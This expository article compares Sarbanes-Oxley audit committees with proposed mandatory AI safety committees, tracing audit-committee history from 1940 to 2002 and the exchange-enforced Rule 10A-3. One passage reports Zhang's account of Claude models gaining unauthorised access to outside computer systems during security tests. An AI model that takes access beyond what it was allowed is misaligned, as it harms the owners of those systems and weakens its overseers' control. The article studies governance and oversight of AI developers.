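# Sarbanes-Oxley audit committees as a model for mandatory AI safety committees

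## What an audit committee does and why it is proposed as a model for AI

An audit committee is a group of directors on a company's board that oversees financial reporting and the outside accountants who check it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, nearly every company listed on a United States stock exchange must have one, and every member must be independent of management. Legal scholars and policy writers now want to borrow from the Act for artificial intelligence. Some want a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, to set up a safety committee of directors to oversee the risks of their models.

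### Boards, auditors and the conflict of interest

The shareholders who own a company elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the executives who run the business day to day. Executives often sit on the board too. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no disqualifying financial or family ties to the company. Which ties disqualify a director depends on the rule being applied. Because a full board has little time for detail, it delegates some of its work to small committees of its members. In 2002, the U.S. Congress defined an audit committee as a body "established by and amongst the board of directors" to oversee accounting, financial reporting and audits. If a company has no such committee, the whole board counts as its audit committee.

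Every year the executives prepare financial statements, which report what the company earned, spent, owns and owes. An external auditor, which is an accounting firm, examines the statements and gives an opinion on them. The auditor tests samples rather than redoing the bookkeeping, and it relies in part on the company's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent, detect and correct errors or breaches in its own work. For example, a control might bar the employee who approves a payment from also sending it. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has already certified about the controls and the figures.

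Executives write the accounts by which shareholders judge them, and their bonuses, share options and sometimes their jobs depend on the numbers. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, they commonly chose the auditor, negotiated its fee and could replace it, so an audit partner who objected to a flattering figure risked losing the client.

An audit committee puts directors who did not prepare the figures between management and the outside auditor. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, list its usual work as reviewing the annual and interim statements with management and the auditors, approving in advance every service the audit firm sells to the company, and running the channel for employee complaints about the accounting. This only partly protects the auditor's independence, because the company still pays the auditor. An opinion piece in Accounting Today applies the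 same concern to AI, arguing that who pays an examiner affects what the examiner is willing to find. It proposes paying AI examiners from a common pool that no single company controls. Congress did not go that far with auditors; it left companies paying them but gave the job of hiring them to the audit committee instead of management.

### Enron, WorldCom and the Act of 2002

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, moved debts and poor investments into partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its own chief financial officer ran some of them. Although Enron had an audit committee, it reported profits and a financial strength that it did not have, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, recorded ordinary running costs, chiefly the fees it paid to use other companies' lines, as long-term investments. That spread the expense over many years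 and let the company report profits while it was losing money. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries in 2002, and the company went bankrupt that July. One accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had audited both companies and approved their accounts.

Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which became law on 30 July 2002. Most of it deals with people other than the audit committee. The Act created a regulator for audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The board can revoke a firm's registration and, for knowing or reckless misconduct, fine it up to $15 million per violation. A lead audit partner must hand over a client after five years. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for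 the firm within the previous year. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, those two officers must pay back bonuses they received in the year after the faulty accounts came out. Companies must also disclose material off-balance-sheet dealings of the kind Enron used.

People often run together three sections of the Act that all concern who vouches for the accounts.

| Section | Who must act | What the law requires |
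|---|---|---|
| 301, the committee mandate | Stock exchanges and company boards | Exchanges must refuse to list a company unless its audit committee consists of independent directors who appoint, pay and oversee the external auditor, and unless the committee has certain further powers |
| 302, executive certification | The chief executive and the chief financial officer | They sign each annual and quarterly report, certifying that they have reviewed it, know of no material untruth in it, and have evaluated the internal controls within the past 90 days |
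| 404, control assessment | Management, then the external auditor | Management assesses every year whether the internal controls over financial reporting work, and the auditor reports on that assessment |

Section 301 changes who supervises whom, while sections 302 and 404 require statements about the accounts and the controls. Before signing under section 302, the two executives must tell the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud that involves management. But a company could certify its accounts and assess its controls without an independent committee, and a committee could hire and question an auditor without a certificate from the chief executive. So a call to do for AI what Sarbanes-Oxley did for accounting can mean quite different things, depending on which section the caller has in mind.

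### The proposals for AI

Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, call for mandatory AI safety committees. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three AI developers with unusual legal structures that their founders presented as protection for a public mission, and concluded that these structures had not removed long-standing boardroom conflicts. OpenAI is their main case. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after nearly 670 of its roughly 700 employees threatened to leave. In May 2024, two people resigned who had led OpenAI's team for controlling far more capable future systems. Fan and Nguyen read the departures as a sign that the company's structure was not protecting safety work.

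Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would keep up with the risks of the company's models, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen do not say the committee could block the release of a model. They concede that the rule would cost young companies money but think the cost is justified.

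The legal precedent Fan and Nguyen offer is weaker than it looks. They point to an SEC regulation on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of listed companies, but the passages they quote only require a company to disclose whether it has such committees and which of their members are not independent. The duty to have an independent audit committee comes from section 301. Fan and Nguyen also use the existing committees to show that their proposal fits with established law, but this doesn't show that those committees did any good.

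Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, discusses Anthropic's planned initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, November 2026). She recounts four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Investigators traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and to badly configured test environments. Zhang infers that AI safety is as much an organisational problem as a technical one, and securities regulators already work to prevent organisational failure. She proposes bringing critical AI-safety controls into the existing system of financial disclosure and auditing, with continuous oversight, regular assessments by outside auditors, and regulators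 who investigate material weaknesses.

Zhang expects shareholders to apply the political pressure that voters have not. An accident, a lawsuit or an investigation can wipe out the value of their shares, so they have reason to want better controls. This reasoning is sound, but it covers harm to outsiders only to the extent that the harm lowers the share price.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint posted before peer review, follows the Act more closely. It starts from the fact that AI companies report on the capabilities, safety and readiness of their own products without independent checks or personal liability for misstatements. It likens this to accounting before 2002, when insiders also knew more than outsiders and had reason to make the figures look better than they were. The preprint borrows four of the Act's provisions: personal certification by executives, independent audit,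 a public oversight body and internal controls. It adds two that have no counterpart in finance. Companies would have to disclose the humanlike features they design into their products, and they could not shift blame for harm onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person. Many of the harms it addresses involve chatbots, including suicides linked to conversations with them, whereas Zhang is concerned with agents that break into computer systems.

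Zhang and *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* both rely on disclosure, controls and outside audit, and neither proposes a board committee. Their models are therefore sections 302 and 404 and the new regulator, much more than section 301. Most related proposals have the same emphasis. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for a private industry of for-profit and non-profit auditors, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), examines how a company's internal audit department could oversee catastrophic risks. The White House Accord of September 2026,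 a voluntary pledge by six technology companies, does include a board committee. Under the Accord, an independent committee of directors oversees the auditors' reports, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

### The argument from analogy

Supporters of a law requiring safety committees in addition to audits have to argue from what happened in accounting to what would happen in AI. That argument has five premises, though the proposals leave much of it unstated.

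1. Executives of AI companies face a conflict like the one in accounting: they vouch for the safety of models, and decide on the release of models, from which they and their company stand to gain.
2. Mandatory independent audit committees eased the conflict in accounting.
3. They did so through features that a legislature can copy, such as the independence of the members and their power to hire the auditor.
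4. A statute can reach the AI companies that matter.
5. The differences between overseeing financial reports and overseeing AI models do not defeat the copy.

If all five hold, there is a good case for a statutory safety committee. Each can fail even if the others hold, and the sections below test each one.

The conflict of interest is the best-supported premise. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) criticises AI developers for deciding what counts as passing for their own models, when no public company may decide that its own accounts deserve a clean audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a review of the safety policies that AI companies publish, found that most of them lacked any mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions, which limits commercial pressure in other dangerous industries. Safety claims closely resemble financial reporting, since in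 both cases insiders report on their own work to people who cannot easily check it. The comparison is weaker for release decisions, because launching a model is a business decision and audit committees do not approve products.

People who agree that the conflict exists may still prefer a remedy other than a committee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers picking their own safety auditors and recommends compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their assessment of the risk. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

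The two premises about accounting need separate evidence. Congress enacted the committee mandate together with executive certification, control assessments and a new regulator for audit firms, so any improvement in company accounts after 2002 may have had little to do with committees. Even clear proof that committees helped would not show which of their features mattered. Simply having a committee is not enough, since Enron had one.

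The proposals differ in which companies they can reach. Section 301 works through the stock exchanges, where a company that breaks the rule can lose its listing. Because this penalty does not affect companies without listed shares, Zhang's hopes depend on AI companies going public. Fan and Nguyen would instead use state corporate law, which also binds private companies, although a company may choose which state's law governs it.

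An auditor compares a company's financial statements with generally accepted accounting principles, which accountants have developed over decades, and the audit committee can ask whether the company followed them. Directors who oversee an AI model have no similarly settled rules to hold its developers to. They would also have to consider what a model might do after release, whereas financial statements mostly describe a year that has ended. These differences could make the audit committee a poor template for release decisions but still a useful one for checking companies' safety claims.

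## From voluntary practice to federal law, 1940 to 2002

The SEC first recommended audit committees in 1940, 62 years before Congress required listed companies to have them. In between, the SEC made companies disclose whether they had a committee, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) made having one a condition of listing. Most of these steps followed a scandal, and many companies were already doing some of what each rule required by the time it was introduced.

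### Recommendation and disclosure, 1940 to 1974

McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, reported total assets of $87 million for 1937. About $20 million of that, in inventory and unpaid customer bills, was fictitious, as were $18 million of its reported sales. SEC commissioner Loomis (1978) said in the speech *Audit Committees* that top managers had run the fraud for about ten years despite outside audits.

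The scandal broke in 1938, and in its 1940 report the SEC recommended that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and arrange the details of the audit. The NYSE had made a similar suggestion in 1939. Neither body set a penalty for companies that didn't comply, and few companies acted. General Motors had a committee from 1939, and some banks and insurers already had one, apparently because statutes required their directors to conduct an audit themselves. A 1970 study that Loomis quotes still found that "interest in audit committees was not widespread".

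The SEC tried again in March 1972, when it endorsed committees of outside directors at all publicly held companies but did not require them. Birkett (1986), in *The Recent History of Corporate Audit Committees*, shows that the SEC soon cited this endorsement in a report to a House subcommittee about the collapse of the Penn Central railroad and what the railroad's directors should have done. In 1974 the SEC amended its rules on proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote. Companies now had a legal duty to name the members of their audit committee or state that they had none, but they did not have to form one.

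The SEC could demand more from companies when settling cases against them. In 1974, the toy maker Mattel settled a case about misleading interim reports by agreeing to set up an audit committee. A 1977 settlement with Killearn required the company's audit committee to review the auditor's pay and findings, examine internal controls, and recommend whether to keep or dismiss the auditor. Birkett points out that such settlements were the only place where the SEC, the exchange, the accounting profession or Congress had spelled out what an audit committee must do. Another SEC investigation showed why committees needed specific duties. National Telephone's audit committee never met, even though its three outside directors knew that the company was short of cash while it published optimistic forecasts.

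### The listing rule of 1977

In the mid-1970s the SEC learned that many large companies had made "questionable payments", often bribes to foreign officials, and had falsified their records to hide them. Hills (1976), a letter from the SEC's chairman to the new chairman of the NYSE, reviewed the SEC's enforcement cases. Some of the companies had no audit committee, and all but one of the rest had a committee that operated for only part of the period or was not wholly independent of management. Roderick Hills suggested that the exchange change its listing policies to achieve the aim "without increasing direct government regulation". He conceded that stricter terms might make an NYSE listing less attractive.

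Six days before Hills wrote, three senators had introduced a bill that would have required audit committees of outside directors, but the Senate took no action on it. The NYSE adopted its own rule in January 1977, and the SEC approved it that March (*Commission Approves NYSE Rule to Require Independent Audit Committees*, 1977). Every domestic company with common stock on the exchange had until 30 June 1978 to set up a committee of directors independent of management or risk losing its listing.

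The rule barred current officers and employees, but it left most other questions to the company's board. A director qualified if he had no relationship that, "in the opinion of its Board of Directors", would interfere with his judgment. Even a former officer could serve if the board approved. Loomis explained that everyone wanted independent directors but had no agreed definition of independence. The SEC was struggling with the same problem in its own disclosure rules.

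In November 1977 a Senate subcommittee urged the accounting profession or the SEC to require auditors to turn away companies without an audit committee. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had recommended such committees since 1967, studied the idea and decided against it. It considered the committees helpful but not necessary for auditors' independence, and it expected people to see a requirement as meddling in corporate governance.

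### Treadway, the banks and the Blue Ribbon Committee

The 1977 rule did not apply to companies listed elsewhere. In 1985, after a series of business failures and the start of congressional hearings on auditors, five accounting and finance associations set up a commission under James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), usually called the Treadway Commission, asked the SEC to require a wholly independent audit committee at every public company, whatever its size, with rare exceptions.

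The commission's evidence was suggestive at best. About 85% of public companies had audit committees, compared with 69% of the companies in SEC fraud cases from 1981 to 1986. The second figure excludes 39 of the 119 cases because researchers could not check whether those companies had a committee, though they probably did not. If none did, the share falls to about 46%. But none of the 39 was listed on the NYSE and many were selling shares to the public for the first time, so the gap may reflect the companies' youth and small size more than their lack of committees. The commission also recognized that most of the companies it could check had committed fraud with an audit committee in place, so it asked for written charters, adequate resources and a yearly letter to shareholders from the committee's chairman as well.

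The SEC turned down the main request in April 1988. It preferred to encourage the exchanges to revisit their own rules, because they could better judge which small companies deserved an exemption, according to *CPA Audit Quality* (1989), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of Congress. The GAO recommended that the SEC reverse its decision.

Banks came under a federal audit committee mandate first. The Treadway Commission had urged bank regulators to take steps like those it wanted from the SEC, and the GAO noted in 1989 that banking rules did not require an independent audit of every bank. After the bank and savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA). It required larger insured banks, whether or not they had listed shares, to have an audit committee of outside directors independent of management.

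The next push answered a general worry about accounting more than any one collapse. In September 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained of a grey area between honest accounts and fraud, in which managers cut corners to report the earnings they wanted. The NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which set the rules for the Nasdaq market, responded by appointing a Blue Ribbon Committee of business, accounting and market leaders. Its ten recommendations, as listed in SEC's *NYSE Chair Richard Grasso, NASD Chair Frank Zarb, and Blue Ribbon Panel* (1999), went to three sets of rule-makers:

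- The exchanges should require at least three independent, financially literate members, one of them with accounting or financial expertise, and a written charter.
- The SEC should require companies to disclose whether the committee had followed its charter, and should have auditors review quarterly accounts before filing.
- Auditing standards should make the auditor discuss with the committee the quality of the company's accounting, as well as its acceptability.

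The proposed test of independence named specific disqualifying ties, such as employment by the company within the past five years. The existing rules were looser. According to *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999), a briefing by the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, the NYSE still deferred to the board's opinion, and the NASD required only a majority of independent members. The Blue Ribbon Committee would have let a board appoint one of the excluded directors in exceptional circumstances if it published its reasons. It also limited its membership proposals to companies worth more than $200 million, which left out about 75% of all US public companies, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

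In December 1999 the SEC approved new audit committee rules from the NYSE, the NASD and the American Stock Exchange. The rules introduced a stricter definition of independence, standards for the number and competence of members, and compulsory charters, according to FindLaw's *New Requirements For Corporate Audit Committees*. The SEC's accompanying rules covered disclosure and quarterly reviews but did not require any company to have an audit committee, according to FindLaw's *Securities Alert* (2000). Twelve years after Treadway, the SEC still left that requirement to the exchanges.

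### The statute of 2002

Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 ended that arrangement. The House passed an accounting reform bill in April 2002, and WorldCom's disclosure in June that it had made false accounting entries removed most of the remaining resistance. Both chambers approved the final text in July by near-unanimous votes. Kirkland & Ellis' *Outside Perspectives* (2003) counts 165 days from the bill's introduction to final passage, and calls the Act the first federal law to require public companies to have wholly independent audit committees. That is right for public companies in general, but Congress had imposed much the same requirement on larger banks in 1991. The law professor Roberta Romano later argued that Congress had ignored the research on independent audit committees.

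The exchanges might have tightened their rules anyway. Before the Act passed, an NYSE committee had proposed majority-independent boards and more responsibilities for audit committees, according to Mondo Visione's *NYSE Board Releases Report of Corporate Accountability and Listing Standards*. Section 301 made the rule harder to undo by ordering the SEC to make every exchange apply the same minimum. Until then, an exchange could soften its own requirement with the SEC's consent, and it had a commercial reason to, since companies choose where to list. Section 301 also gave the audit committee the power to choose and replace the auditor, which the Blue Ribbon Committee had given to the board and the audit committee together.

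### How much each step added

| Step | Companies with any audit committee shortly before | With outside directors only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC endorsement, 1972 | 32% (1970) | – | Birkett |
| SEC disclosure rule, 1974 | 45% (1972) | – | Loomis |
| NYSE listing rule, 1977 | 77% of NYSE companies (1976) | 51% (1976) | NYSE |
| Treadway's proposal, 1987 | 85% | – | National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting |
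| Exchange rules, 1999 | Already a listing condition | About 85% of 860 companies | Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering |

These surveys covered different companies, so small differences between their results mean little. A 1976 repeat of the 1970 survey, by the same researchers, found 87%, ten percentage points above the NYSE's figure for that year.

NYSE's *Independent Audit Committees* (1976), a telephone survey of 150 listed companies, reported that 81 had an "independent" committee, meaning one with at least three outside directors. But 13 of those committees also included an insider or the company's outside lawyer. Adding up the survey's tables gives 68 committees of three or more with only outside directors, and another eight with one or two members. So roughly half the companies already had the kind of committee the 1977 rule would require. The share could be somewhat higher, because the survey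 counted retired officers as insiders and the rule let boards accept some of them. Of the 50 companies with the most shareholders, 34 had at least three outside directors on the committee, compared with 20 of the 50 with the fewest. Several boards without a committee had only one outside director to put on it.

By 2002, audit committee membership was already closer to what Sarbanes-Oxley would require. NYSE companies had been subject to a listing rule for 24 years, and the stricter terms of 1999 had mostly phased in. For a large listed company, the new federal minimum standard and the committee's sole control of the auditor were bigger changes than the requirement to have independent directors on the committee.

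### Two readings of the history

The first reading is that mandates work when they codify a mature practice, but the practice the NYSE codified was widespread and hardly mature. Adoption in the repeated survey rose from 32% to 87% between 1970 and 1976, before the NYSE required anything, and the exchange then required what most of its companies had already begun. Loomis took the first view at the time, and hoped that voluntary change would make "more drastic governmental intervention" unnecessary. The survey figures show only how many companies had committees, however, and some of those committees may have done very little. Harold Williams, who succeeded Hills at the SEC, said in 1979 that some served as window-dressing. In 1987 the Treadway Commission still found great disparities in what committees did and how well they were likely to do it.

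On the second reading, voluntary adoption stalled until scandal led to legislation. This fits the smaller companies that lagged in 1976, and it fits 1940 to 1970 well, because two-thirds of surveyed companies still had no committee after three decades of official encouragement. It fits the early 1970s badly, because adoption rose sharply without a mandate, although regulators were pressing hard. The SEC required companies without a committee to disclose that fact, ordered offenders to create one, and in 1974 sued three outside directors of Penn Central. Birkett, drawing on the researchers behind the 1970 and 1976 surveys, attributes part of the new enthusiasm to directors' fear of liability. Companies did need pressure, but pressure well short of a statute was enough for most of the large ones.

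AI safety committees are only a few years old. On the first reading, a legislature has little to codify yet and could start as the SEC did in 1974, by requiring frontier developers to disclose whether they have such a committee and who sits on it. On the second reading, waiting looks risky, because the companies least interested in oversight are the most likely to hold out until something goes badly wrong, and audit committees took 37 years to get from a recommendation to a listing rule. The record of the 1970s supports starting with disclosure, provided that regulators also make it risky for directors to do nothing. It gives less support for stopping at disclosure, since smaller companies were the slowest to follow. But a mandate written too early can leave a weak test in place for years. In 1977 the NYSE let boards judge the independence of their own members, and it did not replace that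 test until 1999.

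## What the Sarbanes-Oxley mandate requires and how stock exchanges enforce it

Section 301 regulates companies indirectly, through the stock exchanges. It adds section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal statute on stock trading. That section, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the SEC to bar exchanges from listing any company whose audit committee does not meet its standards for independence, control of the auditor, handling of complaints, use of advisers, and funding. The SEC did so in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3 and gave its reasons in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003).

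### The five requirements

Every member of the committee must sit on the company's board and be independent. The SEC reasoned that directors close to management are badly placed to judge accounts on which managers' pay may depend. Several exchanges' rules allowed a board, in exceptional circumstances, to appoint a director who failed the independence test, as the Blue Ribbon Committee had proposed. Congress did not include this exception in the Act, and the SEC declined to add it or to consider waivers for individual companies.

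The committee must be directly responsible for appointing and overseeing the external auditor, which reports to it. It has the final say on the audit fee and can dismiss the auditor. It also settles disputes between the auditor and management over the accounts, so a chief financial officer can no longer win one by threatening to find another firm. Where shareholders vote on the choice of auditor, any recommendation to them must come from the committee. A neighbouring provision of the Act requires the committee to approve the auditor's services in advance, which stops management from rewarding a compliant auditor with consulting work. The provision waives advance approval only for non-audit work that the company did not at first recognize as such and that comes to no more than 5% of what it pays the auditor that year.

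The mandate does not cover internal auditors, the employees who check the company's work. The SEC asked whether the committee should hire and oversee them too. Most commenters opposed requiring this, and the SEC left it out, even though internal auditors had found WorldCom's false entries.

The committee must also set up procedures for complaints about accounting, controls and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Without these procedures, the committee would depend on what management and the auditors chose to tell it, and employees who noticed something wrong might keep quiet for fear of reprisals. The SEC didn't prescribe a procedure, because what works in a company with thousands of employees may not suit one with a handful. Most of those who wanted a standard procedure were consultants and firms that sell complaint-handling services,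 though some investors' representatives wanted one too.

The audit committee may hire its own lawyers and other experts, so it need not rely on people chosen by management when management's conduct is in question. The company must pay the auditor and these advisers whatever the committee considers appropriate. The SEC also required companies to cover the committee's ordinary running costs, and it set no ceiling. If management controlled the money, it could keep the committee from using its other powers by refusing to pay.

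### The auditor's duties and the financial expert

The Act also requires the auditor to tell the committee about the company's critical accounting policies and any alternative treatments the auditor has discussed with management, including which treatment the auditor prefers. A company can often record the same transaction in more than one acceptable way, so the committee learns when the auditor wanted a more cautious one. The auditor must also share other important written communications with management, such as the list of errors that management left uncorrected.

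Under a 1995 provision, an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts and the failure to remedy it is serious enough to affect the auditor's opinion or make the auditor resign. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC, whether or not the auditor resigns, so the committee and board can't keep a serious violation inside the company by ignoring it.

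None of this requires anyone on the committee to understand accounting. Congress dealt with competence separately in section 407, which requires a company only to disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one financial expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. Fan and Nguyen's proposal for AI is stricter because it would require every member to have expertise.

### The SEC's test of independence

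Section 301 bars audit committee members from taking certain fees from the company or being affiliated with it. Rule 10A-3 defines both disqualifications and is published as *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. As of 16 June 2026, the eCFR listed no amendment to the rule after January 2008.

The fee test bars an audit committee member from accepting "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. It also counts fees that go to the member's spouse, minor children, or adult children who share the member's home. If the member is a partner or executive officer of a firm that gives the company accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advice, the firm's fees count too, even if other people do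 all the work. Some companies and their advisers asked for a minimum amount, but the SEC didn't set one because it considered a minimum inconsistent with the word "any" in the statute. A member may still draw fixed retirement pay for past work if it doesn't depend on further service.

Under the affiliation test, an affiliate is someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under the same control as the company. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or any other means. Most directors can avoid this analysis by relying on a safe harbour, under which the SEC treats a person as not in control if he or she is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of the company's voting shares. A director who owns more than 10% can still qualify, but the company has to examine all the facts.

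The SEC's test can disqualify a director over a legal fee of a few hundred dollars, but may allow one who holds shares worth hundreds of millions. This fits the SEC's aim, which was for committees to serve shareholders. An AI safety committee would also have to protect people who own no shares. If a legislature copied the SEC's test, a director who stood to make a fortune from a model's commercial success could qualify.

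Companies going public get time to comply, because their boards often consist mainly of insiders and venture capital investors. They need one independent member on the audit committee at first, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. The SEC had proposed to exempt only one member for 90 days, but most commenters thought this too strict. An AI company going public would have the same year to comply.

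The other exemptions mostly concern foreign law or issuers that have no board. Trusts that passively hold assets fall outside the rule. Foreign companies may seat employees who are not executives on the committee where national law or a collective agreement provides for it, as in Germany. They may also use a separate board of auditors if their home country's rules call for one. A company that relies on one of these foreign exemptions, or on the extra time for new listings, must disclose this and assess whether it weakens the committee. Small companies and controlled companies have no exemption, although the exchanges excuse controlled companies from some other rules on board independence.

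### The exchanges' own tests

Rule 10A-3 sets a minimum standard, and the SEC expected the exchanges to build on it. The rule largely leaves three matters to the exchanges: business dealings other than the professional services it lists, ties through relatives it doesn't cover, and past relationships. A director on the audit committee has to meet both the SEC's and the exchange's independence requirements.

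Suppose a chief financial officer retires and a year later joins the same company's audit committee while drawing a fixed pension. She passes the SEC's test, which covers only current ties and exempts pensions like hers. The SEC expected exchanges to have a look-back period, a number of years during which a former employee does not count as independent. She fails the exchange's test if that period is long enough to cover her retirement. Without a look-back period, she could end up overseeing accounts she had prepared herself. Under the NYSE's original rule of 1977, the board could have approved her.

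A director can also pass an exchange's test but fail the SEC's. A partner in a law firm that earns a few thousand dollars a year from the company fails the SEC's test, but in 2003 he could have passed the tests of several exchanges, which still disregarded small fees. He may remain on the board if the exchange's other rules allow it, but he can't sit on the audit committee.

### From breach to delisting

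The mandate reaches a company through several steps.

1. Congress gave the SEC 270 days from the Act's passage to adopt a rule.
2. The SEC's rule required each exchange to propose matching listing standards by 15 July 2003 and to have final ones in place by 1 December.
3. Most listed companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 if that came sooner. Small and foreign companies had until 31 July 2005.
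4. A company must promptly tell its exchange once an executive officer learns of a material breach. The exchange then sends the company a deficiency notice.
5. The company gets an opportunity to correct the problem, with a right to a hearing and an appeal.
6. If the company doesn't correct it, the exchange delists its shares.

The SEC set no general deadline for correcting a breach. Some commenters suggested 30 or 90 days, and others wanted each exchange to choose. The SEC let the exchanges choose but expected them to have definite deadlines. If a member loses their independence for reasons beyond their control, however, the SEC's rule says an exchange may let them stay only until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever ends sooner. The SEC gave the example of a partner in a law firm that does no work for the company, who loses their independence when the company buys one of the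 firm's clients.

This system relies heavily on companies to report themselves. The SEC chose not to require regular confirmations of compliance from them, though two exchanges told it they already required such confirmations or planned to.

### Whether the threat is credible

Delisting hurts the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect, because it makes their shares harder to sell. It also ends the duty it is meant to enforce, because Rule 10A-3 covers only listed companies. A company whose shares trade only over the counter, outside any exchange, does not need an independent audit committee. The exchange also loses a paying customer.

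Counts of deficiency notices and delistings would show how often exchanges act on the threat of delisting, but neither section 301 nor Rule 10A-3 requires exchanges to publish them. The incentives suggest that the threat works well for committee membership. A single resignation can put a company in breach, but a single appointment can usually fix it, at a tiny fraction of the cost of losing a listing. Executives with shares or options in the company would also lose money if it were delisted. Exchanges should therefore seldom have to delist a company over committee membership.

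The threat of delisting is weaker when a company badly wants what the rule forbids. In 1984 General Motors announced a new class of common stock with half a vote per share, although the NYSE had long required one vote per share. The NYSE balked at enforcing its rule and two years later asked the SEC for permission to relax it, as the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, recounts in *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990). Section 301 bars exchanges from backing down in this way on audit committees, but an exchange still has a commercial reason not to delist a large company.

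A listing rule could probably get a listed AI company to appoint a safety committee, but it would be a poor way to make the company hold back a profitable model. The company might well fight, and the exchange would then have to punish shareholders for a decision many of them supported.

### Why the SEC needed Congress

The General Motors dispute also led to a court ruling that helps explain why the mandate is in a statute. In July 1988 the SEC adopted its own rule instead of approving the NYSE's looser one. The SEC's rule barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights, even with the shareholders' consent. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule, and the court struck it down in June 1990.

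The Exchange Act allowed the SEC to amend an exchange's rules to further the purposes of the Act. The SEC argued that fair shareholder voting was one of those purposes, citing the Act's section on proxies, through which absent shareholders vote. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress was mainly concerned in that section with the information voters receive. It thought the SEC's reading had no clear limit, because the same argument would let the SEC set rules on independent directors, independent audit committees and other matters that state law had traditionally governed. The SEC also argued that exchanges would otherwise compete for listings by lowering their standards. The court rejected that argument too, because it could justify federal control of all corporate law. The court wrote that the SEC "must turn to Congress" if it thought shareholders needed more than information and fair procedures.

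The court ruled only on the voting rule, mentioned audit committees merely as an example, and left open whether other parts of the Act might support such a rule. Still, after 1990 an SEC rule imposing audit committees on listed companies would have faced an obvious legal challenge. The SEC had turned down the Treadway Commission's request two years before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain its earlier caution. But the ruling did leave the SEC dependent on the exchanges to propose their own rules, which the SEC could encourage and approve, as it did in 1999. Section 301 removed that dependence by expressly instructing the SEC to impose the standards.

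### Listing rules after the Nasdaq case

A more recent ruling limits what exchanges can do on their own initiative. In 2021 the SEC approved Nasdaq rules on board diversity. According to McDermott's *Fifth Circuit Vacates Order Approving Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*, companies had to publish statistics on their directors and either have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the approval in 2023. The full court vacated it in December 2024 by nine votes to eight, according to Cahill's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules* (2025).

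In 1990 the SEC had imposed a rule, whereas here it had only approved one that Nasdaq proposed. The Exchange Act bars exchanges from using their authority under it to regulate matters unrelated to its purposes or to the running of the exchange, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains. The Fifth Circuit's majority took those purposes to be mainly preventing speculation, manipulation and fraud, and removing barriers to competition between exchanges, and it decided that board diversity had too little to do with them. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Nasdaq told its listed companies that it would not seek further review, according to BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit* (2024).

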